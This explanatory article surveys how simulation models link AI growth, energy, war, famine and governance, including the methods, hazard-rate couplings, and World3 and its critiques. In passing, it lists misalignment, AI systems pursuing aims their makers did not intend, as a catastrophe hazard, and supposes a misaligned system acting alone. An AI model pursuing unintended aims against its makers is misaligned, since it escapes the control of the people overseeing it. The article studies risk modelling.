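# Simulations of AI-driven catastrophe that link climate, nuclear war, famine and governance

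## What these simulations are and how they are built

Simulations of AI-driven catastrophe are computer models in which increasingly capable artificial intelligence (AI) affects the size of the human population by changing other systems, such as energy supply, climate, international politics and farming. In a typical chain of events, more capable AI needs more data centres, which need electricity, water, metals and chips. Scarcity of these resources intensifies rivalry between states and raises the risk of war. A large war, especially a nuclear one, cuts food production. The resulting hunger kills people, and more die because a government that is losing staff, revenue and authority distributes the remaining food less effectively.

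To simulate the chain, a modeller writes each step as a rule with a number in it, such as how much electricity use rises for a given increase in AI, or how many people die for a given shortfall in calories. The modeller then picks a starting year and has a computer apply the rules repeatedly to produce a set of curves. These show what would happen if the rules and starting values held, including how many people would be alive in 2075, which link would do the most damage, and how far the population curve would move if states kept a year's grain in store. Testing whether the rules do hold requires evidence from outside the model.

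### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, and events can prove it wrong. A scenario describes only what would follow from an assumption, whether or not the assumption comes true. International Futures (IFs), a free model of 188 countries built at the University of Denver, is a tool for scenarios. It "does not predict a single future", according to the Pardee Institute's *IFs Methodology*. Researchers at the Pardee Institute ran IFs to 2070 twice, once with civil conflict continuing on its present course and once with it ending in 2025, to estimate how much future extreme poverty conflict accounts for. Their finding is the difference between the two runs, so the comparison is still valid even though civil conflict did not end in 2025.

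Scott, Solórzano and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact*, explain that the baseline run in IFs, called the "Current Path", assumes no seismic policy changes and no low-probability, high-impact events. Nuclear war is such an event, so a smooth population curve on the Current Path is not evidence that a war won't disrupt population trends.

Readers can easily mistake a simulation's output for a forecast when it is a date. Apocalypse Clock, a self-published web tool that scores 23 global threats, shows a year in large type at the top of its page. Its *Mission statement* describes that year as the upper edge of a model range and labels the whole exercise "Not a validated forecast of collapse, extinction or catastrophe", but many visitors will remember only the year. To avoid this confusion, *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a planet-wide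 prediction platform, not yet built, with two separate kinds of query. One would return the most likely future, and the other would work out what follows from a premise the user supplies.

### Stocks, flows and loops

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as people, grain or warheads. A flow is the rate at which a stock rises or falls, such as births and deaths for people, or harvests and meals for grain. A feedback loop is a chain of effects through which a change in one quantity leads to further change in that same quantity. A reinforcing loop enlarges the first change, and a balancing loop counteracts it.

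Jehn (2023), in *Simulating the end of the world*, describes a reinforcing loop in famine. A society that loses many people produces and trades less food, so more people starve, which reduces production and trade further. But population and food are also connected by a balancing loop. Sabin Roman, in a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), edited by Beard, Rees and colleagues, traces this loop to the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that a growing population eats into its food supply until scarcity checks the growth. When the population falls instead, each death leaves more food for the survivors.

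Which feedback loop dominates can depend on a single number. In an imaginary country, 100 million people each eat one ration a year, and a normal harvest is exactly 100 million rations. A drought cuts one harvest to 90 million rations, so 10 million people go short. Half of them die, leaving a population of 95 million when the rains return.

Suppose that every million people lost cuts the normal harvest by half a million rations, because the survivors keep farming the best land. The next harvest is 97.5 million rations, so everyone eats and the famine ends. Suppose instead that every million people lost cuts the harvest by two million rations, because ports, irrigation and fertiliser plants stop when too few people are left to run them. The next harvest is then 90 million rations again. Five million people go short even in perfect weather, and 2.5 million of them die. The total number of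 people lost then grows by half each year, from 5 million to 7.5 million to 11.25 million, and 62 million people remain at the end of the sixth year.

In symbols, let *L* be the number of people lost so far and *k* the rations lost for each person lost. The shortfall is (*k* − 1) × *L*. If *k* is above 1, half of that shortfall is added to *L* every year; if *k* is 1 or less, there is no shortfall and the dying stops. The value 1 is therefore a threshold, a value at which the model switches to different behaviour. On one side of it the country recovers from the drought. On the other, the same drought leads to collapse, meaning a large, lasting loss of population and social organisation. (Extinction is the death of every human, and a model of collapse is not automatically a model of extinction.)

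The drought, *k* and the assumption that half of the hungry die are exogenous in this example, meaning that the modeller set them from outside. Population, harvest and deaths after the first year are endogenous because the model's equations produce them. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) calls an outside push a "forcing" and points out that strong feedback can hide the forcing that set it off. An observer who arrived in the sixth year of the imaginary famine would find idle ports and no drought, and would probably conclude that the idle ports had caused the famine.

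Roman further argues that the last shock cannot fully explain a society's collapse, because earthquakes, invasions and droughts had struck such societies many times before they collapsed. A theory must also explain how the society became fragile. The same objection applies to models of AI catastrophe. A modeller who inserts a nuclear war in 2040 can trace its effect on harvests, but cannot learn from the run whether AI made the war more likely.

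### Four ways to build such a model

| Method | What the modeller supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| System dynamics | Starting stocks and equations for the flows between them | A curve through time for each stock |
| Agent-based simulation | Many simulated people, groups or states, and rules for how each one acts | Large-scale patterns that no single rule contains, and a count of who survived |
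| Monte Carlo | A model, plus a range or probability distribution for each uncertain input | A spread of outcomes over hundreds or thousands of runs |
| Quantified scenario | A written story of the future, with numbers attached to its turns | Figures that follow the story, such as yearly losses |

The imaginary famine is a very small example of system dynamics, a method the engineer Jay Forrester developed in the 1950s. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) describes the method as coupled differential equations with delays, inspired by the management of military operations. It led to World3, the global model behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*. A current example, *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), compares growing energy demand with the supply from all sources. The growth rates of AI and non-AI demand are set outside the model,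 which leaves out population, agriculture and climate change. The model can show when a given growth rate would reach a limit, but not why AI would grow at that rate or how hungry people or rival governments would respond.

Agent-based models start from individuals. In Jehn's comparison, a modeller using equations would track total population, food reserves and disease, while an agent-based modeller would have each simulated person look for food and then count who starved. The difference matters when resources are unevenly distributed, because a country can have enough food on average while a third of its people starve. Jehn also describes a simulation of prehistoric Europe by Kondor and colleagues in which groups avoid places near aggressive neighbours and crowd into defensible ones. Even with deaths from fighting set to zero, the simulation reproduced the population booms and busts that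 archaeologists see in radiocarbon data, which a model counting only battle casualties would have missed.

Some recent simulations use agents that run on language models. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) has such agents share a common resource and reports rounds played, survivors, inequality and overshoot. In one version of the game, groups running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 10.8 rounds and groups running on Qwen 3.5 Flash averaged 2.8, so the choice of language model is evidently a large assumption.

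Monte Carlo runs a model many times, so it can be combined with any of the others. A modeller unsure of *k* in the famine example could draw it at random, evenly between 0.5 and 2, and run the model a thousand times. Losses would keep growing in about two thirds of the runs, because two thirds of the values between 0.5 and 2 lie above 1. That fraction depends entirely on the chosen range, so it doesn't estimate the chance of such a famine in a real country.

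Governments often use written scenarios without equations, such as the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning aid for British policymakers. A quantified scenario adds numbers, as *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* does for AI, climate, synthetic biology and financial markets up to 2075. This method can include events that nobody knows how to put into an equation, such as a government losing its legitimacy, but it relies on the author's judgement to link the steps. If the author changes the growth of AI, they have to revise each later number by hand, whereas a causal model recalculates everything through to the death toll.

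Roman sorts quantitative models of collapse a little differently, into agent-based models, integrated world models and low-dimensional models. The last two consist mainly of equations and differ in size. Integrated world models such as World3 have many variables and sub-models, which makes them the most realistic and the hardest to understand. Low-dimensional models have only a few variables. Roman and Erika Palmer built one that represents the Western Roman Empire through army size, territory and coinage. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) extends another small model of society and nature.

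Roman further divides the small models into economic ones, in which people rationally maximise their own benefit, and ecological ones, which borrow equations from the study of animal populations. Roman prefers the ecological models, arguing that the assumption of rational behaviour lacks empirical support and that a run of economic papers on Easter Island added parameters without fitting the archaeology any better. Agent-based models have a related weakness, because they contain so many adjustable rules that a good match with the historical record may show only that the modeller adjusted them well.

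### What exists

No published model appears to compute the whole chain from AI growth to population, and no established school of research works on the problem under one name. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, started from 3,437 documents and sorted the literature on global catastrophic and existential risk into ten clusters, including separate ones for AI, climate change, pandemics and food security. Early work assessed each hazard separately, which later authors have criticised. Even less work has been done on modelling whole societies. In 2023, Jehn knew of only a handful of such models, while a single hydrology paper could bring 47 models into one framework.

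Many models cover a single link in the chain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs economic growth against the risk that AI causes human extinction, and mentions nuclear war only as a possible addition to a background risk. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes the start of the chain qualitatively, sketching how limits on skilled labour, water and electricity would make a nation's AI growth follow an S-shaped curve, and how drawing on foreign resources would delay the levelling off.

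A few models combine several links. Dolgonosov (2020), in *A knowledge-based model of civilization under climate change*, has equations for population, knowledge, the share of fossil fuels, carbon dioxide and temperature. Across about 90 scenarios, two parameters decided the outcome: how sensitive the population is to warming, and how fast knowledge is lost. Dolgonosov calculates that present civilisation is on the boundary between a stable population of more than 10 billion and extinction. A small error in either parameter would therefore reverse the result, which makes it better evidence about the model's sensitivity than about the future. *Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries* (2025) is more abstract, with equations linking political and social crises to the Earth's environmental limits. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (2025) considers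 whether a later version of World3 could include the resources used by computing.

IFs has the widest coverage of these models. The Pardee Institute's *Getting Started* lists twelve linked submodules, including agriculture, demographics, energy, environment, governance and international politics. The registry entry in IAMC's *Model scope and methods* classes its solution as "myopic", meaning that it works forward one year at a time without foresight. On paper, IFs therefore has most of the later links, but there is a gap at the start. Scott and colleagues added indices of AI progress in 2017 but left the effects of AI on everything else for future research. They also projected that general AI would arrive between 2040 and 2050, which now looks much too late.

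Two works come closest to the full subject. The 2075 study quantifies AI and climate together, but it measures economic loss and recommends mortality modelling as further work. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) computes collapse and recovery over 1,000 years for ten imagined futures of civilisation. Its model has two stocks, technology and resources. Each year technology rises and resources fall, each by a fixed amount. Collapse comes when resources run out or when a random draw falls below the hazard rate, which is the annual chance of a catastrophe given that it has not happened yet. Technology then drops to a fraction of its former level, society lies dormant for some decades, and part of the resource stock returns. The simulation runs each future 200 times with slightly varied inputs.

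Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. In "Big Brother is Watching", an authoritarian world short of resources, the first collapse came after roughly 200 years on average, and there were nearly ten collapses within the millennium. Simple arithmetic accounts for most of these collapses. The initial stock of 400 resource units, used at 1.2 a year, lasts 333 years unless a catastrophe comes sooner. After each collapse, society lies dormant for 40 years and recovers 15% of the initial stock, enough for another 50 years. "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden" never collapsed, and could not have, because the authors set both resource depletion and the hazard rate to zero.

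Blanco and colleagues chose values for the depth of collapse and the speed of recovery to suit each future's form of government, and they say these values are "not based on empirical observation". Across most of the collapse-prone futures, the rate of resource depletion and the share of resources recovered after a collapse mattered most. This ranking describes how the model behaves, and it applies to the real world only to the extent that the chosen values are realistic.

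The model omits most of the steps from AI to famine and has no equations for population, food or war. AI enters through the hazard rate, which covers several dangers, including misalignment (AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend). That rate stays constant however far technology advances. Technology affects no other variable in the equations either, so the share of it that survives a collapse made almost no difference to the results.

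## Phases, couplings and compound risk

A phase is a part of a simulated run in which one set of rules or growth rates holds. Blanco and colleagues' model of the technosphere alternates between two sets of rules, one for growth and one for the dormant decades after a collapse, so each stretch of growth or dormancy is a phase. A run can have a single phase even if the population falls from 8 billion to 2 billion, as long as the same unchanged equation applies throughout.

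A model with phases needs a rule for when each phase ends. To link its domains, it also needs couplings, which are rules for how the state of one domain affects another, such as how climate changes the chance of war.

### Three ways to end a phase

An invented model might start in 2028 with AI using 2% of the world's electricity, a share that doubles every four years. This phase of peaceful growth ends when a war breaks out, which the modeller can set to happen on a fixed date, at a threshold or at random. These options differ in what happens to the war if AI grows more slowly, with its share doubling only every eight years.

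If the date of the war is fixed at 2040, it starts then at either speed, and no policy inside the model can postpone it. The modeller also sets the order of events. If a grain crisis is fixed at 2035, war follows it in every run, but this is no evidence that grain crises lead to wars. A fixed date is still a sensible choice for studying consequences. The Pardee Institute, for example, did not need to explain how peace came about in its run without civil conflict.

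A threshold rule might start the war when AI's share of electricity reaches 16%. That takes three doublings, so the war starts in 2040 if AI grows quickly and in 2052 if it grows slowly. The date is now a result of the model, but the modeller has assumed that electricity use drives states to war and that it does so at 16%. An error in that figure matters less when growth is fast. Raising the threshold to 32% delays the war by four years if the share doubles every four years, but by sixteen if the share rises by one percentage point a year.

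Real thresholds are hard to locate, and some may not exist. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND for the US government, discusses models in which the circulation of the oceans and atmosphere shifts to a different equilibrium. The report calls it "deeply uncertain" whether such shifts would happen, and at what point.

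For a random start, the computer draws a number between 0 and 1 each simulated year and begins the war if the number is below 0.005, which is a hazard rate of 0.5% a year. Out of 1,000 runs, about five have a war in the first year and about 370 are still at peace after two centuries, so modellers can learn very little from a single run. Slowing AI down doesn't change the risk of war, because nothing connects the hazard rate to AI. A constant rate also means that war is no more likely in the twentieth year of an arms race than in the first. The modeller can remove both assumptions by letting the rate rise with AI's share of electricity, but then has to choose how steeply it rises.

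The evidence for hazard rates is much better for some events than for others. Willis and colleagues use the geological record to put the chance of a volcanic supereruption at 0.0067% a year, or about one every 15,000 years. The estimates they report for nuclear war over the whole 21st century range from negligible to more than 80%. An 80% chance spread evenly over a hundred years is about 1.6% a year, so a modeller could find expert support for almost any annual rate between zero and 1.6%.

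A model can also combine these methods, as Blanco and colleagues did by letting growth end either at a resource threshold or at random.

### Four couplings

In disaster research, a "hazard" is a harmful event or process, such as a drought or a war, whereas a hazard rate is the chance that one begins. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the United Nations disaster office, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) separate the hazard from exposure (the people and property in its way) and vulnerability (whatever makes them easier to harm). Couplings between hazards can act on any of these three. Four kinds of coupling cover most of what a simulation needs.

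| Coupling | Example | Effect in the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | A flaw in one widely used AI model shuts down power grids and hospitals in the same hour | The flaw raises the hazard rates of both failures |
| Triggering | A pandemic leads to a war | The pandemic raises the hazard rate of war |
| Worse damage | A heatwave arrives during a blackout, when fans and air conditioning do not work | The blackout raises the number of deaths per heatwave |
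| Weaker response | After a nuclear war, nobody is able to deflect an approaching asteroid | The war lowers a stock of response capacity, and losses from later hazards rise |

The asteroid example comes from Willis and colleagues, who point out that a severe pandemic or nuclear war could strain planetary defence. The war removes the engineers who would have deflected the asteroid and the officials who would have evacuated the area, but it doesn't change the asteroid's path or size.

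Worse damage and weaker response both raise the death toll, but they are worth keeping separate because they affect later disasters differently. A blackout makes a heatwave deadlier but adds little to the death toll from, say, a volcanic eruption, whereas a government without staff or money handles every later disaster badly. The remedies also differ, because hospitals can buy generators to prepare for a blackout, but generators can't replace a health ministry. Stauffer and colleagues list the ability to bypass established response and recovery capacity among the characteristics that the most dangerous hazards share.

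Real events are harder to sort than the examples in the table. Suppose a country has a drought in 2031 and goes to war with a neighbour in 2033. The drought and the war could have a common cause, if a warming climate dried out the fields and also melted the ice over a shipping route that the two states are fighting over. The drought could have triggered the war, if herders drove their animals across the border in search of water and fights over wells escalated. The war may instead have been coming anyway, but the drought had emptied the granaries, so a blockade starved twice as many people as it would have in a normal year. Or the government may have sent its lorries and doctors to the drought region and been unable to evacuate the border towns. Several of these accounts could be true together, or none of them.

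A modeller can test whether a drought triggers wars or makes them deadlier by rerunning the simulation a thousand times with the same warming but normal rainfall. If wars become rarer, the drought was a trigger. If they are as common as before but kill fewer people, the drought was making them deadlier. To see whether a weaker response contributed to the deaths, the modeller brings the drought back but holds response capacity at its pre-drought level. Any deaths this prevents were due to the weaker response.

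Rerunning a simulation only reveals the rules that the modeller wrote. Nobody can rerun a real country's history, so to test whether drought leads to war, a historian has to compare many droughts and wars, including droughts that no war followed. The comparison also has to hold warming and other shared causes constant, or two effects of the same cause will look as if one triggered the other.

### When risks add up

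Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw the same distinction for infrastructure. Several services may fail together because they share a weakness or because one failure spreads to the others. Failures are correlated in both cases, so correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade. They also work out how each case affects the way risks combine, and the result is less obvious than the common remark that connected risks "do not add up".

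Take two invented disasters. Each has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade, and each would kill 100 million people. The expected deaths, meaning the probability multiplied by the toll, are 10 million for each disaster and 20 million for the pair. This total stays the same whether the disasters are independent or always arrive together. As Sienicki and Sienicki explain, expected losses add without any assumption of independence, provided that they are in the same units and that nobody is counted twice. (A person who starves in a blockade after a drought belongs in the toll of the drought or of the war, but not both.)

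Correlation changes the chance of the worst outcome. If two disasters each have a 10% chance of happening and would each kill 100 million people, the chance that both happen is 1% when they are independent and 10% when a common cause always brings them together. A world that could recover from 100 million deaths but not from 200 million would be ten times as likely to fail in the second case, even though the expected toll is the same. Correlation also changes the chance of at least one disaster, which is 19% when they are independent and 10% when they always coincide.

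Causal interaction changes the losses themselves. Suppose that hospitals overflow when the two disasters coincide, and the combined toll is 300 million instead of 200 million. The ratio of the combined toll to the sum of the separate tolls, here 1.5, is called an interaction multiplier. The 2075 study also uses one. If the disasters are independent, they coincide so rarely that the multiplier raises expected deaths only from 20 million to 21 million. If a common cause always brings them together, expected deaths rise to 30 million. A modeller who includes a multiplier but treats the disasters as independent will therefore conclude that interaction hardly matters.

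Couplings also strengthen one another. In another invented example, war has a hazard rate of 0.5% a year and would kill 1 billion people. The chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ, where *h* is the yearly hazard rate, or 9.5% over 20 years. Expected deaths over that period, counting one war at most, are 95 million. A food crisis then triples the hazard rate and, by emptying grain stores, doubles the deaths from a war.

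| Effect of the food crisis | Chance of war in 20 years | Deaths if war comes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 1 billion | 95 million |
| Triples the hazard rate | 26% | 1 billion | about 260 million |
| Doubles the deaths | 9.5% | 2 billion | about 190 million |
| Does both | 26% | 2 billion | about 520 million |

Together, the two effects multiply expected deaths by about five and a half. The factor falls short of six because tripling the yearly rate does not quite triple the chance over 20 years. Taken alone, the higher hazard rate adds about 165 million expected deaths, and the deadlier war adds 95 million. Adding both to the original 95 million gives roughly 355 million, which is about 165 million too few. The missing deaths occur in wars that would not have happened without the food crisis, which also makes them twice as deadly.

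### Estimating couplings from past events

The factors of three and two in that example are made up, but a real model needs estimates. Szymanski, Lin and colleagues tried to estimate such numbers for 50 global risks, including water crises, cyber attacks and failures of global governance, in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013). They started from a World Economic Forum survey in which more than 1,000 experts rated how likely each risk was and identified pairs that influence each other. The answers gave 515 links, so each risk was linked to about 20 others on average.

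In the model by Szymanski and colleagues, each risk is either active or inactive in a given month. An inactive risk can start by itself, and each active neighbour adds to its monthly hazard rate. They compare this to house fires in a city, where some houses catch fire on their own and others catch it from next door. If λ is the risk's own rate plus the contributions of its active neighbours, the chance that it starts that month is 1 − e^(−λ). A risk with a rate of 0.01 and no active neighbours has about a 1% chance of starting. With three active neighbours that each add 0.005, the chance rises to about 2.5%.

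To fit the rates, the researchers searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia for the months between 2000 and 2012 in which each risk was active. The model with links between risks matched this record significantly better than a version in which every risk started alone. Severe income disparity was the risk most likely to start by itself, and it set off the most other risks. Cyber attacks started often but set off few other risks.

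This is evidence that global crises cluster, but weaker evidence that they cause one another. The model's links between risks are equally strong in both directions and come from expert opinion. The model also has no term for a common cause, so if a recession triggered two risks a month apart, the fitting procedure would tend to attribute the second to contagion from the first.

Szymanski and colleagues found that their equations have a single stable state, which also limits the model's use for studying collapse. Whichever risks are active at the start of a run, the expected number of active risks settles towards the same level, because recovering from one risk is no harder when others are active. Crises can spread in such a model, but they can't push the world into a state from which it never recovers.

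### The damage rule

A model of collapse needs a rule for how losses build up from one disaster to the next. Suppose that a disaster destroys 15% of a country's capacity to feed and govern itself, and that the country fails once it has lost 80%. If the losses add, the country fails at the sixth disaster, when they reach 90%. If each disaster does twice the damage of the one before, the losses are 15%, 30% and 60%, and the country fails at the third. (These sum to 105%, so the program needs a cap at 100%.) A modeller could equally assume that each disaster destroys 15% of whatever is left, in which case the country fails at the tenth.

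If a disaster strikes every ten years from 2030, the country fails in 2050 under the doubling rule, in 2080 if losses add, and in 2120 if each disaster takes a share of what remains. All three rules give the same loss for the first disaster, which may be the only one for which the modeller has data.

Each rule fits a different situation. Adding equal losses makes sense if each disaster strikes a separate region of about the same size. Taking a share of the remainder suits disasters that hit everything still standing. Escalating damage describes a country whose response weakens each time, but doubling the damage with each disaster is a strong assumption. With a factor of 1.5, failure comes at the fourth disaster instead of the third.

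Whether the country fails depends on repair as well as damage. If it can rebuild 15 percentage points of capacity in the ten years between disasters, it never fails under the additive rule, because it has always recovered before the next one. Under the doubling rule, the same repairs delay failure by only one disaster.

### One hazard at a time, or the whole system

Government risk assessments usually avoid these problems by treating hazards separately. In 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required an assessment of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. In the resulting RAND report, Willis and colleagues separately assessed AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. They examined how each hazard could unfold, how it would affect people, ecosystems and societies, and how good the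 evidence was. They focused on direct effects, although their summary of nuclear war also mentions billions of possible indirect deaths.

Willis and colleagues decided against making probabilities the main result. An AI catastrophe has no precedent, supereruptions are extremely rare, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. They argue that comparing such different dangers mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Describing each process in turn at least lets a reader see which steps are well understood.

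The report's last chapter describes interactions between hazards only in words, so a modeller can learn the direction of a coupling from it but not the size. A pandemic could raise the risk of war, warming could spread diseases to new regions, and the shock of a very large comet could trigger a supervolcanic eruption. AI could make several of the other hazards more likely, but it could also speed up vaccine development or help astronomers find asteroids.

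Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, think that lists of this kind are a poor way to understand the problem. They think much of the field confuses hazards with risk, and would rather say that humanity faces "global catastrophic risk – not risks". Their rough benchmark for a global catastrophe is the death of 10% of the world's population. Stauffer and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 killed around 0.1%.

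Arnscheidt and colleagues divide the risk into hazards, amplification, vulnerability and latent risk. Amplification occurs when a hazard causes a catastrophe much larger than its direct impact. In 2021, for example, a container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Human responses can also amplify a hazard, as when governments restrict food exports after a price shock and push prices up further. Arnscheidt and colleagues also include cases where one hazard triggers another, or where coinciding hazards do more damage than they would separately. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a similar process for AI, in which a disturbance spreads through connected systems and compounds until it transforms the whole.

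A system's vulnerability determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard will cause. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that vulnerability has been growing because the world has become more connected, less diverse and more dependent on advanced technology. They borrow an image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. The argument is hard to settle because they accept that connections protect against small shocks, but do not measure how much of this protection the world has gained for each increase in its exposure to large ones.

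Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. One example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If the spraying stopped suddenly, the planet would warm quickly. A simulation would represent this warming as a rule that has no effect until the phase changes. A war that grounded the aircraft would cause rapid warming on top of its other damage, and an analyst who assessed war and climate separately could easily miss the connection.

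Arnscheidt and colleagues present their framework as a way of organising research and say it is not a complete causal model. It contains no equations or estimates, so a modeller can use it to decide where to look for couplings but not how strong to make them. They also admit that their framing, in which a hazard occurs with some probability, works poorly when hazards trigger one another or develop slowly.

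Stauffer and colleagues drew on 254 responses to a survey of experts, a literature review and consultations to identify which of 302 hazards could escalate globally. They found 10, including deadly pandemics, international armed conflict and infrastructure disruption. They treated AI and climate change separately from these 10, as processes that can create, modify or amplify other hazards. A modeller who followed this approach would let AI alter the hazard rates and damage of war, disease and infrastructure failure, and would give AI its own hazard rate only for dangers that involve no other hazard, such as a misaligned system acting alone.

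## World3, its descendants and the attempt to add AI

World3 simulates the world's population, industry, farming, natural resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. A team led by Dennis Meadows at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it for the Club of Rome, an international think tank, and published twelve runs in *The Limits to Growth* in 1972. Most end in collapse. World3 has no wars, epidemics or other random shocks, so its feedback loops turn growth into decline. Later researchers refitted it to newer data, wrote much smaller models of the same process and, in 2025, added pollution from AI data centres.

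### How growth turns into collapse

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, describe five linked sectors in World3: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Wang and Zhi (2025), in *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*, count 12 state variables, the stocks the program carries forward from one time step to the next. These include four age groups of people, factories and machines, farmland and its fertility, remaining non-renewable resources, and long-lived pollution.

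Two reinforcing loops produce the growth. A larger population has more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later. Investment builds factories, whose output pays for further investment. Both loops need food, metals and fuel, but the model has limited farmland and a fixed stock of non-renewable resources.

The best-known run, called the standard run or "business as usual", keeps the parameters at their late 20th-century values. Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, explains how it ends in collapse. As resources run down, extracting them takes a growing share of industrial capital, which leaves less for farming, health, education and new factories. In a world with 100 factories, for example, 10 might supply metal and fuel to the rest. Once miners have to work poorer ores, that takes 40 factories, leaving 60 for everything else. If those 60 can't both supply the farms and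 replace the factories that wear out, there will be fewer factories the next year, and the ores will be poorer still. The investment loop then shrinks industry instead of growing it, so food production falls, and population follows.

Delays carry growth past the level the planet can support, which the modellers call overshoot. By default, World3 assumes that pollution takes 20 years to do harm. If emissions double every 20 years, then by the time people find the damage intolerable, they have already released twice as much pollution as is causing it. The damage would double even if all emissions stopped immediately, leaving aside whatever nature absorbs. Births also respond slowly, because parents in the model take about 20 years to notice that people are living longer.

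### More resources, a different collapse

In the standard run, growth stops around the present day and a sharp decline begins around 2030. A second run doubles the initial stock of non-renewable resources. Industry then grows for longer, but pollution builds up until it damages health and harvests, and the population still collapses.

Doubling the stock of resources helps so little because use keeps growing. A stock that would last 100 years at the present rate of use lasts only 44 years if use grows by 3.5% a year. Twice the stock lasts 60 years, only 16 years longer. When the doubled stock runs out, the world is using resources at eight times the present rate, compared with four and a half times when the original stock runs out. If pollution rises in step with use, doubling the stock also leads to much more pollution.

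Herrington sets these two runs beside two others from the same family.

| Run | Added assumption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | None | Collapse from resource depletion |
| Double resources | Twice the non-renewable resources | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Double resources, plus exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline as technology becomes more expensive, but no collapse |
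| Stabilised world | The same technology, plus smaller families, limits on industrial output and priority for health and education | Population levels off and welfare stays high |

The first two runs use the same equations and differ only in the modeller's estimate of the resource stock. The equations produce an overshoot in both runs, but the estimate determines what people die of.

### Criticisms and replies

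In the 1970s, economists objected that World3 has no prices. Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow argued that as a scarce resource becomes more expensive, companies use less of it and look for substitutes. Solow also expected the public to demand higher taxes on scarce resources. Herrington replies that this has not happened, and that governments instead subsidise fossil fuels by an amount equal to 6.5% of world output. This reply holds up well for pollution, because polluters rarely pay for the damage they do, but it is weaker for metals and fuels, whose market prices can rise without any tax. Jørgen Randers, one of the original modellers, later accepted that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed, and expected pollution to halt growth instead.

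Other critics thought that the modellers underestimated human ingenuity. Herrington points to the comprehensive-technology run, which ends in decline even though technology improves by 4% a year and pollution emissions fall to about half their 2000 level by 2040. But that decline comes from the assumption that the cost of technology rises, which a critic who expects technology to become cheaper would also dispute.

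A third criticism is that the model's results depend too heavily on its exact numbers. Sam Cole and colleagues argued in 1973 that small changes to a few coefficients could turn growth into collapse, and that starting the model in 1850 moved the collapse by twenty years. Defenders answered that changing the starting year also requires refitting the other parameters to history. The economist William Nordhaus called the exercise "measurement without data". Jay Forrester, whose earlier world model was the basis for World3, replied that Nordhaus had treated curved relationships as straight lines, and that the purpose was to explore feedback loops, not to predict dates.

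Supporters also point out that most runs end in collapse whatever the assumptions. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a single parameter value, but not that the equations are right, because every run uses the same ones. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* disagrees with the supporters, arguing that nobody can set World3's thousands of parameters realistically enough to trust its long-term results.

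World3 also treats the whole world as a single unit, so it can't show a famine in one region, a local shortage of water or electricity near a cluster of data centres, or an arms race or nuclear war between countries. Earth4All, a successor published for the fiftieth anniversary of *The Limits to Growth*, adds regions, inequality and social tension. In its pessimistic scenario, "Too Little Too Late", well-being declines gradually, without the sharp drops of World3. Kessous's *Integrating the Social Dimension into World3* adds social structure to the original model to study how inequality affects its stability.

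### Comparisons with data

Graham Turner compared the 1972 runs with real data in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and each time found the standard run the closest. Herrington repeated the comparison with World3-03, the 2004 version, using ten variables and the four runs in the table above. A run counted as a close fit for a variable if the level and recent rate of change it produced were both near the data, and ties counted for every run involved. In the manuscript submitted to the journal, comprehensive technology was among the closest fits for seven variables, double resources for six, the standard run for four and the stabilised world for three. Results for two variables were inconclusive.

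These counts are weak evidence about which future is coming, because the four runs hardly diverge before 2020. For human welfare, comprehensive technology fit best only because its rate of change was within the permitted 50% of the data, while two other runs were off by 62% and 67%. Herrington notes that another year of data could reverse such a result. The resource data could not distinguish the standard run from the run with double resources, because Herrington measured resources as the fraction remaining from 1900, and the two runs follow the same curve on that scale. The close fit is still decent evidence for the decades of growth that all four runs share.

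Pasqualino et al. (2015) recalibrated World3-03 to data from 1995 to 2012, starting from the run with double resources. Actual investment in services, food productivity and pollution control was higher than the model had projected. Pasqualino et al. acknowledge that non-renewable resources and persistent pollution, the two causes of collapse in World3, are hard to check against available data.

Nebel and colleagues used an algorithm to adjust 35 parameters so that the model better matched eight data series, most of them covering 50 years. The overall error was 18% lower than in the standard run, although the fit for food and human welfare got worse. Some of the new values are hard to take literally. The delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to more than 110, and the fraction of people in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, which would mean more workers than people available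 to work. When a parameter fits best at an impossible value, either an equation is wrong or the data measure something different from what the model represents. Nebel and colleagues used carbon dioxide to represent all pollution, which they think may explain the change in the pollution curve.

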